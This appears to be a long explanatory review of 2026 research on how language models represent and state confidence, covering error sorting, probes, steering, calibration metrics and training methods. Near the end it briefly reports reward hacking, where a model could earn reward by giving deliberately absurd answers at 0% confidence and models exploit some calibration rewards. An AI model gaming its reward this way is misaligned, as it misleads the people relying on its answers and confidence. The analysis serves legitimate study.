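To test what a model knew, the researchers asked it each question six times, with three solved examples in the prompt. They took its most probable answer once and sampled the other five. The model counted as knowing the answer if all six replies matched the key exactly, and as not knowing it if none did. They excluded questions where only some replies matched, 3% to 5% of the total. The three base models knew about two-thirds of the answers on the TriviaQA test and about a third on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

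The researchers then put a new introduction before the questions that a model had answered correctly all six times. Depending on the setting, the model got 3% to 14% of them wrong. Even an instruction to be accurate could cause errors. After the sentence "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. But the introduction may not have caused all of these errors, because the new prompts also contained one solved example instead of three. In a separate check, removing the examples changed about a fifth of the labels for what a model knew.

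They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. Each needs a cut-off between certain and uncertain. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that gave the smallest total of

wrong answers rated certain + right answers rated uncertain

using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions counted as certain, depending on the model, the test and the measure.

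The published rates give a rough count for each cell for Mistral-7B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The model knew 646 of the answers and didn't know 318. With realistic prompts, it got about 32 (4.94%) of the known ones wrong, and 17.6% of such errors were certain as measured by token probability. The table uses the names from *HACK*.

| | Certain of the wrong answer | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the right answer | "Certainty misalignment": about 6 | "Hesitation": about 26 |
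| Doesn't know it | "Uninformed guess": not reported | "Informed hedging": not reported |

The bottom row would contain about 318 errors if the model also failed all the unknown questions under the new prompts, but the paper doesn't divide them by certainty. The model was rarely certain of a wrong answer when it knew the right one, at about six in 1,000 questions on the first test and about 11 on Natural Questions. These errors made up about 2% of all errors on both tests. The name "informed hedging" is misleading because it refers to spread-out probabilities or varied answers, and a reply in that cell can still sound as sure as one in any other.

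In some of these results, a fairly low probability was enough for an answer to count as "certain". For one test of the Mistral base model, the cut-off was a probability of 0.5, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. But the finding doesn't depend on such a low cut-off, because about 20% of errors in the instruction-tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9. Choosing the cut-off from the natural mix of right and wrong answers, in which errors are scarce, would have lowered the cut-off and made errors held with certainty look more common.

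These errors also tend to recur on the same questions when the introduction before the question changes, and they do so more often than chance would predict. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the sets of high-certainty errors under two different introductions overlapped by 41% on average, measured as shared questions divided by all the questions in either set. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by only 14%.

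The researchers checked their knowledge labels by steering the model. For each type of error, they added the average difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers to the model's hidden states. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. Steering can't supply a fact the model never learned, so the gap supports the labels. The corrections on unknown questions suggest that six failed attempts don't always mean the model lacks the answer.

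### One assured sentence, three possible causes

The sentence "Margaret Ellery was born on 9 June 1867" could come from a guess, a sincere mistake or a lapse.

Suppose a model says Ellery was born in 1867, when the correct year is 1871. If the model is guessing, its probabilities or hidden states usually show it. If the mistake is sincere, the model may have learned the wrong year from a text that printed it, or confused the year of Ellery's wedding with the year of her birth. It then recalls 1867 in much the same way as it recalls that Einstein was born in 1879. If the error is a lapse, the model answers 1871 every time someone asks plainly, but writes 1867 when the user mentions a school project.

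The argument from error is most nearly right about sincere mistakes. But someone reading a single reply can't tell which of the three cases has occurred, because the wording is the same in each.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, estimated how common such causes are. They sorted language models' errors by testing what each model knew and sampling repeated answers. On TriviaQA, 37% of the errors came from missing knowledge and 48% from incorrect knowledge. In another 11%, the model had the right knowledge but something in the question led it to a wrong answer. Both the proportions and the sorting rules were very different on other tests, so these aren't general rates.

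The categories also overlap. Cheang and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of fact, so some of their associated errors could be lapses that a different wording would have corrected. A model that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace may well give Honolulu when the question is worded differently.

### Attempts to find the missing signal

Some of these errors may appear to lack an internal warning only because researchers used the wrong detector. For instance, *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) found that the best score for detecting severe errors in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.92, was not the best for history, where the top AUROC was only 0.75.

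Simhi and colleagues tested the reply directly on lapses. Methods that relied on token probabilities or repeated answers did much worse on errors the model made with certainty than on errors in general. Probes on hidden states did only slightly worse, and extra training on these high-certainty errors improved them a little. So a model's outputs can look certain during a lapse while its hidden states still show signs of error. The sincere mistake is a better candidate for an error with no warning, and the best probe that Cheang and colleagues tried on associated errors reached only 0.69.

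Another reply is that repeated questioning would expose these errors. Asking the same question again doesn't help much, since agreement among answers had an AUROC of only 0.62 for associated errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tried rewording the questions instead. They tested two models with 8 and 12 billion parameters on factual questions, and varied the phrasing, the instructions and the sampling settings. They sorted the questions that a model had first answered wrongly into three groups:

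- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version of the question produced the right answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version did, but the model expressed doubt at least once.
- **Confabulation:** every version produced a wrong answer with no expression of doubt.

With ten rewordings of each question, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the prompt also invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. This suggests that for most of the errors first classed as confabulations, the model would admit doubt at least once when invited to.

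This is good evidence against inferring from a single confident reply that a model has no inner warning of its error, but errors qualified easily for both of the larger groups. One expression of doubt, under any version of the question, was enough to move an error out of the confabulation group. The sorting also doesn't show how often the same invitation made the models doubt correct answers, so their doubt may not have been a useful warning.

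One right answer was also enough for an error to count as a semantic illusion. On a typical question in that group, the models answered only 13% to 17% of the 30 rewordings correctly, and some of those answers could have been lucky guesses. *HACK* required six right answers out of six to count a question as known. That difference is largely why known questions account for only about 9% of the errors in the Mistral count above, while semantic illusions account for 62% of the errors here.

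Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50% of the few remaining confabulations, compared with 36% of semantic illusions, though results varied widely between detectors. Detectors that used hidden states did better on confabulations than those that used the model's words or the consistency of its answers. This is compatible with the results for associated errors, because Kim and colleagues didn't separate associated errors from unassociated ones, and hidden states may have done well mainly on questions about which the models had learned very little.

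A more promising test is to change the question and see how the answer changes. In an example from Tong and colleagues, a model is asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton, possibly because it associates the record label more strongly with him.

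Their detector works in two stages:

1. Blank out each key phrase in turn and measure how far the model's preference shifts between the two candidates.
2. Remove an influential phrase, then repeat the measurements on the phrases that remain.

If a misleading phrase caused the error, removing it should let the model recover the right answer, whereas removing a phrase that supported a correct answer should leave the model undecided. A classifier trained on these changes in the model's answers estimates whether the original answer was wrong.

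On questions about scientists that the model had the knowledge to answer, this method had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for the best hidden-state detector and 0.52 for semantic entropy. The classifier also scored 0.93 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings without retraining. When the researchers included questions about scientists that the model lacked the knowledge to answer, the score fell to 0.79.

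The method scored even higher on TriviaQA, at 0.95, although misleading phrases accounted for only 11% of the errors there. It may therefore be detecting something besides the cause that Tong and colleagues propose. The method also needs a rival answer to compare with the model's own, and on two of the open-ended tests another language model had to supply one.

The result shows that some confident errors can be detected even though hidden-state detectors largely miss them. But the detector finds them by running the model many times on altered questions and comparing the results. A single run on the original question involves no such comparison, so the model may have had no warning to express when it wrote "Eric Clapton".

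## How a model produces its statement of confidence

If a chatbot says it is 95% sure of Margaret Ellery's birth date, something in its hidden states made "95" a likely next token. That could be the same information that lets a probe predict errors, or it could be a tendency to give every answer a high number. Checking the chatbot's answers against an answer key can't show which. In 2026, several research groups tried to find out by changing models' hidden states and seeing how the stated confidence changed.

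Researchers have interpreted their results on models' stated confidence very differently. Some concluded that the number a model gives reflects a sophisticated self-evaluation. Others think that models hold accurate information about their chances of being right but fail to use it when they state a number, or that the number mostly measures whether a model will stand by its answer.

### A judgement stored after the answer

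*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model computes its confidence. The model might compute it only when someone asks for it, using the question and its answer, which the paper calls just-in-time computation. Or it might compute it automatically as it finishes the answer and retrieve the stored result when asked, which the paper calls cached retrieval.

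The experiments mostly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, the model's short answer, a line break, and instructions for rating its confidence, ending in a colon. A hidden state depends only on the text up to its own position, so the hidden state at the line break cannot depend on the later request for a rating. If it affects the rating, the model must have computed some of the relevant information before the request.

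To steer the model, the researchers averaged its hidden states for answers it had given high confidence ratings and subtracted the average for answers it had given low ones. They then added or subtracted this difference in new trials. Doing so at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, where the model is about to write its rating, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break, or at the position just before the answer, had no effect.

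Next, they hid the answer from the model by replacing the input for each answer token with an average from other trials. Ratings that had been high fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original hidden state at one position and one layer at a time, a method called activation patching. Restoring the state at the line break recovered part of the rating, with the best recovery at layer 25. Restoring it at the colon recovered almost all of the rating, but only after layer 30.

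The hidden state at the line break might hold only the content of the answer, not a judgement about it. Researchers tested this by swapping hidden states between questions. Suppose a model is sure about Einstein's birth date and unsure about Ellery's. If the line break holds a judgement, copying its hidden state from the Ellery prompt into the Einstein prompt should lower the model's confidence, even though the text is still about Einstein. In the experiment, states from low-confidence answers lowered confidence, and states from high-confidence answers raised it. Both effects were larger than those of swapping states between answers with similar confidence ratings.

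Finally, the researchers blocked attention between positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Stopping the colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control test. Stopping the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. The model therefore seems to collect information from the answer at the line break, then use it when it writes the rating.

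This is good evidence about where the information is and when the model uses it, because several methods agree and the altered hidden states stayed within their normal range. The line break also mattered in Qwen2.5 7B, on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and in a reasoning model, Magistral Small. But cached retrieval is only part of the mechanism. Most ratings stayed the same despite the blocking, and with the original, longer prompt, blocking the colon from attending to the line break had no effect. That prompt had more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the two, and the model may have passed the information through those tokens or done some of the computation there.

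### More information, but no better ranking

Kumaran and colleagues also asked what the stored judgement contains. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, which fits the weak correlations in the earlier study of 30 models. A probe on the hidden state at the line break explained 38% of it. They conclude that the rating reflects the model's evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, not just how easily the model produced it.

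The comparison favours the probe because it is trained to predict the ratings from thousands of numbers. A more serious problem is that the extra information in the ratings may not be about whether the answer is right. The model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. So the ratings reflected more than token probabilities but were a slightly worse guide to which answers were right. The variation in the ratings that token probabilities don't explain could come from the topic, the familiarity of a name or the form of the answer.

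### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) describe models' inaccurate confidence ratings as "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". They studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mainly in their base versions. They asked the models for only an answer to a problem, only a rating of their chance of solving it, or both.

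Miao and Ungar measured a model's real chance of answering a question correctly by having it try 50 times. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the hidden state at the end of the answer-only prompt predicted this success rate well, with a correlation of 0.80. Another probe, on the rating-only prompt, predicted the stated confidence. They then compared the directions that the two probes read, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. The cosine was below 0.04 in every layer.

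Two probes can read perpendicular directions in a hidden state and still agree. For example, if two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first is perpendicular to a probe that reads only the second, but their predictions always match. A tiny cosine is also what chance would produce, because two random directions in a space with about 4,000 dimensions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero.

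Miao and Ungar ran further tests that partly answer this objection. When they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. The strongest correlation they could find between the two sets of directions was 0.40. But when they computed the directions by subtracting average hidden states, as Kumaran and colleagues had, the cosine between them reached 0.26. In these models, stated confidence seems to be weakly linked to accuracy.

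The cosine fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt required both a confidence rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for engagement, which would raise its confidence on the hardest problems. But the prompt puts the rating before the solution, and they read the hidden states before the model had written anything, so there was no written reasoning to contaminate the rating. The reversal must come from the prompt, perhaps from the instruction to solve the problem afterwards.

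A negative cosine also suggests that the models gave higher ratings to problems they were more likely to fail. An AUROC below 0.5 for the joint ratings would have confirmed this, but the paper doesn't report one.

Steering the models along the confidence direction changed their ratings. As the steering strength increased from −0.75 to 0.75, Llama's average confidence on mathematics problems rose from 18% to 86%. A direction found on mathematics also raised Llama's ratings on trivia from 6% to 77%, but raised Qwen's only from 53% to 64%. Directions found in the base models also changed ratings in the instruction-tuned versions.

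The direction may represent how high a number the model has been instructed to give, rather than how sure the model is. Miao and Ungar found the direction by comparing hidden states under 11 versions of the rating prompt, many of which included instructions on how confident to be. One began "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities" and included an instruction to rate most problems below 20.

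### Components that raise the rating

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that make it give wrong answers a high confidence rating. They had instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, each with 3 billion parameters, answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. They then replaced each wrong answer that had a high rating with the right answer and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

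In some cases, the model's preference for high ratings then fell sharply, so it had been more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one. Zhao and colleagues used these cases to trace which components caused this difference. Most of the components with a measurable effect were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across three sets of questions. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 1% of the total, reduced the preference for high ratings over low ones by 74% to 79%.

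These components seem to respond to whether an answer is the one the model gave, not to whether it is false. In a control test on Qwen, the researchers replaced the model's answer with a different wrong answer of the same type. The preference for high ratings fell by 7.71 on their scale, compared with 8.50 when they substituted the correct answer. In the Ellery example, a model like this would be more confident in its own answer, 1867, than in either the correct 1871 or another wrong answer, such as 1869.

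*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports a similar bias in six open models. The models gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers that the prompt attributed to a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the model's overconfidence.

### Corrections that could erase the differences

Zhao and colleagues then altered the ten most important components while the model gave its ratings, either replacing their output with an average or steering it away from overconfidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about well-known and obscure subjects, these changes cut Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 97%.

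A single low score for every answer would cut the ECE too, without telling anyone which answers to believe. Zhao and colleagues don't report an AUROC, which would settle the matter, but they do report the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model that always states its average accuracy, *a*, the score is

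a × (1 − a)² + (1 − a) × a² = a(1 − a)

which is 0.16 when the accuracy is 20%. Only ratings that separate right answers from wrong ones can score lower than this. The table shows some of the results on PopQA.

| Model | Change to the components | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama | Replaced with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Llama | Steered, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
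| Qwen | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen | Steered, strength 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen | Steered, strength 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

The change that gave Llama its lowest ECE also gave it almost the same Brier score as a model that is right 20% of the time and rates every answer at 20%. If Llama's accuracy was roughly 20%, users may have learned nothing about individual answers from its ratings, despite the low ECE. Qwen's figures at strength 0.8 look even more suspicious, because its ECE and Brier score are both 0.170. We'd expect them to match if nearly all its ratings had dropped to zero, since a model that rates every answer at zero has an ECE and a Brier score that both equal its accuracy.

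The gentler steering, at strength 0.5, did better. Llama was right 20% of the time and Qwen 17%, so giving every answer the same rating would produce Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.14 at best. The gentler steering beat both scores, so its ratings probably still separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, though the unsteered ratings may have done so just as well.

Zhao and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which leaves the model unchanged and rescales its ratings using a curve fitted from stated confidence to accuracy on labelled answers. It gave a lower ECE than their best intervention in all four comparisons they report (0.008 against 0.018 for Llama on PopQA). They present their interventions as evidence about the components, not as a better way to calibrate the ratings, and the interventions do show that these components push the ratings up.

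*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) points out that a uniform rescaling moves every prediction in the same direction, so it can't both lower confidence that is too high and raise confidence that is too low. Its method sets the strength of the intervention separately for each answer, using a probe that estimates whether the answer is a confident error.

Miao and Ungar's correction also treats each question separately:

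1. A probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question and predicts the model's success rate.
2. A table of earlier results gives the steering strength that produces that level of confidence on average.
3. The model states its confidence 50 times with that steering, and the average becomes its rating.

On mathematics problems, this correction reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. But the steered rating is an inexact copy of the probe's prediction, so printing the prediction itself would have been at least as useful to a user. The correction shows that the hidden states contain useful information and that steering can set the rating to almost any level, but not that the model could have used that information unaided.

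It is also hard to tell how much better the corrected ratings are than a constant, meaning the same rating for every problem. Miao and Ungar compute the Brier score against the model's success rate over 50 attempts, so a constant does well if most problems are about equally hard. If the token probabilities they report were all close to 1, their other figures imply that the best constant would score about 0.036 for Llama, 0.035 for Mistral and 0.02 for Qwen. The corrected ratings scored 0.024, 0.021 and 0.035. On that rough estimate, they beat a constant for Llama and Mistral but not for Qwen.

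### Readiness to stand by an answer

Kumaran's follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what a model's confidence rating predicts. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or to abstain by replying "I don't know". The model did not know about this choice when it gave the rating.

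For four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, ratings on a ten-category scale predicted the choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well, with a median difference of 0.02. They also predicted whether the answer was right better than the ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65.

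In four reasoning models, the ratings again predicted the model's choice better than they predicted the truth, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test. But token probabilities lost their advantage, and the ratings predicted the truth better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. This may be because a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its written reasoning, so the probability of its final answer misses much of it.

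A rating could predict a model's choice better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, even if the rating is only the model's estimate of being right. If a model commits whenever its rating is above 70, the rating will predict the choice perfectly, however inaccurate it is. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for whether the answer was correct was 0.49, no better than chance.

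The "richer" evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues had found in the ratings added little to token probabilities for telling right answers from wrong ones on these tests. Kumaran concludes that a rating mainly expresses the model's readiness to commit to an answer.

But someone who was sincere and mistaken would show the same pattern. A person who had read the wrong date for Ellery would be sure of 1867 and refuse to withdraw it. The part of their confidence that wasn't based on good evidence would predict their choice but not whether it was correct. They would still be estimating whether they were right, but doing it badly. Kumaran's analysis can't distinguish a bad estimate from a separate readiness to commit, and the paper accepts that a badly calibrated estimate can still count as confidence.

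The hidden states of Gemma 4 also predicted whether the model would abstain better than whether its answer was correct. Just after the answer, before the model was given the option of abstaining, a probe predicted its later choice with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, even after Kumaran removed everything that the steering direction shared with token probabilities. The model's ratings and its later choices therefore seem to draw on some of the same information.

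"Commitment" can also mean pressing on with a line of reasoning instead of going back to revise it. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), steering along a direction for this commitment changed stated confidence by less than one point on average on a 0-to-9 scale. Steering to lower confidence along a direction derived from the confidence ratings usually changed it by more than two points. So a model's stated confidence isn't a general readiness to continue what it is doing.

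*The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in Qwen3 that affects both backtracking and stated confidence. The researchers showed the model 400 unfinished solutions to competition problems and asked whether each would probably lead to the right answer. Steering the model one way along this direction made it answer "yes" more often. When they inverted the question, the same steering made it answer "yes" less often, so the direction affected the model's judgement of the solution and not just its tendency to agree.

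### Why the interpretations differ

The studies tested different models at different moments and measured different things.

| Study | Models | When the model gave its rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Mainly Gemma 3 27B | After a short answer | Changes in the rating after interventions |
| Miao and Ungar | Three with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Without answering, or before answering | Angles between directions |
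| Zhao and colleagues | Two with 3 billion parameters, one with 7 billion | After the answer | Calibration after interventions |
| *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* | Eight, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B | After the answer | Prediction of truth and of a later choice |

Size could matter, since a larger model might draw on more information when it rates itself. But the stored judgement also appeared in Qwen2.5 7B, which is as small as Miao and Ungar's models. Models of similar size can also differ. Kumaran compared the directions for stated confidence and token probability in the layers that best predicted abstention. Their cosine similarity was about 0.80 in Gemma 3 27B but only 0.35 to 0.48 in Gemma 4 31B. Miao and Ungar also worked mainly with base models, while the other researchers used models tuned to act as assistants.

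The timing of the rating probably matters more, because a model can judge a particular answer only after writing it. Miao and Ungar studied forecasts made before any answer, and Kumaran and colleagues studied ratings of a finished answer, so both could be right.

It isn't always better for a model to rate its confidence after answering, because it may favour the answer it has just given. This may be why models were less overconfident when researchers asked for the confidence score separately, as *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reported. A rating given before the answer can affect the answer, because it becomes part of the text the model works from. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested this kind of influence by inserting confidence figures of 10%, 50% or 95% after a mistaken step in a model's working. The models' own figures had rarely reflected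 such mistakes, but the inserted ones affected how the models continued.

Much of the apparent disagreement about whether the directions are separate comes from how researchers compute them. Directions from trained probes were almost perpendicular both in Miao and Ungar's models and in Gemma 4, where the cosine between the directions for correctness and for the later choice was −0.01. Directions from average hidden states gave positive cosines in both studies. The comparisons differ, since one involves accuracy and the other token probability, but the results suggest that a near-zero cosine isn't proof that a model's words are unrelated to its knowledge.

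The idea of a failed readout also assumes that the hidden states hold more information about the truth than the model's outputs reveal. In Gemma 4, the correctness probe's AUROC of 0.66 was about the same as that from combining the model's ratings with its token probabilities. The token probabilities already revealed the useful information that the ratings omitted. The probe found no further accurate self-knowledge, at least at that position in the text.

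The most plausible account combines parts of all three interpretations. A model evaluates its answer soon after writing it, and this evaluation affects both its confidence rating and whether it later stands by the answer. The evaluation is only loosely related to whether the answer is right, and some components raise the rating either way. The studies provide much stronger evidence for when the evaluation happens than for what it measures.

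### From a number to a tone

These results on ratings don't directly apply to tone, because the judgement that Kumaran and colleagues found forms at the end of the answer, too late to change its wording. A hedge such as "I think it was 1867" has to depend on a signal that forms before the hedge is written. The known-name and unknown-name directions, for example, act early enough to affect whether a model answers at all.

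The same experiments do show that a model can give an unhedged answer and still rate it low. The answers were usually only a few tokens long, and a check with GPT-4o mini found no hedges in any of them. Yet the model's ratings of these answers ranged from high to low and averaged only 0.55, so the lack of hedges did not indicate a high rating.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, from August 2026, is the best test of whether tone and numbers share a mechanism. It compared three ways that Qwen3-4B expresses doubt, using short stories in which someone hides an object in one of several places. The clues ruled out every place but one in 150 stories and left more than one possibility in the other 300, where the model should have expressed doubt about any particular place.

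The researchers gave the model three ways to express doubt. They started a sentence, such as "The stamp", which the model had to continue with a word like "is" or "might". They also tried telling it to say "I don't know" if the clues didn't settle the question, or asking it for a confidence score from 1 to 5. They then looked for features that responded to uncertainty and also made "might" or "could" more likely. They boosted the 20 strongest of these in cases where the model had been wrongly certain.

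| Form of doubt | Wrongly certain | Errors corrected by boosting the features |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic markers | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The features that controlled the model's wording also had some effect on whether it abstained, but almost none on its confidence scores. A model's choice between "is" and "might be" can therefore depend on information that hardly affects its stated confidence, so findings about one may not hold for the other.

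The researchers also suppressed these features in the 206 stories where the model had correctly written something like "might", and it stopped expressing doubt in every one. But when they suppressed the 20 strongest features for certainty, the model still expressed certainty in every story where it should have. They conclude that the model expresses certainty by default, and expresses doubt only when a small group of features overrides that default.

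If that is right, a model can write a plain "was" without any inner state of confidence. In the wrongly certain sentences, some of the uncertainty features were active, but fewer than usual and at about two-thirds of their normal strength. The model had some internal sign of doubt, but it was too weak to change the verb. This result is close to a direct counterexample to the argument from error.

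The comparison with scores is less secure. The prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes-or-no question, without having it answer first, and the researchers counted only a 5 as certain. A model that had worked out that the clues didn't settle the question could reasonably give a 5 to mean it was sure of that, so some of the 241 "errors" may have been correct. The scores were also hard to change because the model had given 5 an average probability of 0.95 in these cases.

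The stories also gave the model all the relevant information, so its uncertainty came from the clues, whereas uncertainty about Margaret Ellery would come from a gap in what it had learned. Boosting the same features also produced more doubt in Chinese and Italian versions of the stories and in questions about everyday events, such as whether someone could eat soup from a bucket. But the researchers didn't test whether failing to recall a fact activates these features.

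Tone can also follow the user's wording. A post on the forum LessWrong, *llm hallucinations an internal tug of war*, used patching to study how a model's style changes when the user sounds certain or uncertain. If a model is merely echoing the user's tone, its hedging or confidence is not evidence of whether it has registered a gap in its own knowledge.

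## Training a model's words to match its inner signals

If a model's wording doesn't depend on its internal signals about what it knows, developers could try to train the model so that it does. Most attempts have used stated confidence, because a number is easier to score than a tone. Some researchers fine-tune a model on examples with corrected confidence figures, and others reward it for figures that turn out to be accurate. Accurate figures would help readers however the model produced them, but they wouldn't prove that it had used its internal signals, since it could have learned which questions tend to be hard.

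### Observed accuracy as the label

In 2022, Lin and colleagues used an early version of this method to fine-tune GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer, with observed accuracy as the label. In later versions, researchers ask a model each training question many times and use the share of right answers as the label. If it gives Ellery's birth year correctly once in ten attempts, the label is about 10%. Researchers need an answer key only to make the labels, not to use the trained model.

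*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether training Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, would make its stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones on new questions. Cacioli registered the plan publicly before collecting any evaluation data. Before training, Gemma gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance.

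Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a confidence target based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. This target measures observed accuracy, although Cacioli calls it self-consistency, because ten identical wrong answers get a target of 5%. Cacioli also planned to keep only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers.

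The filter ruined the experiment. Gemma had answered 963 questions correctly in all ten attempts and 729 in none, so the filter removed nearly every example of low confidence. Most of the 1,107 remaining examples had a target of 95%, and the model learned to write high confidence figures whatever the question. Its AUROC fell to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, which was a "Stop" result under the registered decision rules.

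Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which the plan hadn't included. The AUROC rose to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the targets randomly among the questions, the AUROC was only 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format. Accuracy still fell, to 49.7%, but it had fallen just as far with the filter, so the false answers probably didn't cause the drop.

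The rescued model stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% for almost every answer. Its 5% answers were right 22.3% of the time and its 95% answers 77.1%, so both figures were 17 to 18 percentage points too extreme. Cacioli describes the training as compressing a nearly perfect signal, the number of right answers in ten samples, which had an AUROC of 0.999. But counting right answers requires the answer key, so the model never had that signal. Cacioli also accepts that the model may have learned surface features of easy and hard questions. The result comes from one small model and needs a registered replication.

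### A reward for honest probabilities

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning, which needs no labels for confidence. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer, used as a penalty. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

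Suppose the date 1867 for Ellery has a 15% chance of being right. The expected penalty is

0.15 × (1 − q)² + 0.85 × q² = (q − 0.15)² + 0.1275

The model can't change the 0.1275, and the other part is zero only when *q* is 0.15. A scoring rule is called proper if the true probability always does best under it.

| Stated confidence | Expected points for a right answer | Expected penalty | Expected reward |
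|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 15% | 0.15 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.250 | −0.100 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0.768 | −0.618 |

The penalty alone would be a bad reward, because a model could avoid it by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence, while an honest guess at 15% would be penalized 0.128 on average. Damani and colleagues note that earlier methods, which scored only the confidence, could be exploited this way. With both terms, an answer that has probability *p* of being correct, stated with confidence *p*, gets an average reward of *p*², so the answer most likely to be correct gets the highest average reward.

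A logarithmic penalty is also proper, but it has no upper limit. If it were added to the points for a right answer, the model would again earn more from a deliberate error at 0% confidence than from any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examines a wider family of combined rewards and reports that models exploit some of them on practical datasets.

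Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They also tested it on six question sets they had not used in training, including trivia, science and mathematics.

| Reward | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
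| Right answers and Brier score | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for right answers was 63.0% accurate on HotpotQA, and its calibration error (ECE) was the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR lowered accuracy only slightly, to 62.1%, and almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. On unfamiliar questions, the ECE was seven times as high but the AUROC barely changed, so the RLCR model could still rank its answers about as well, but its stated confidence no longer matched its accuracy. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

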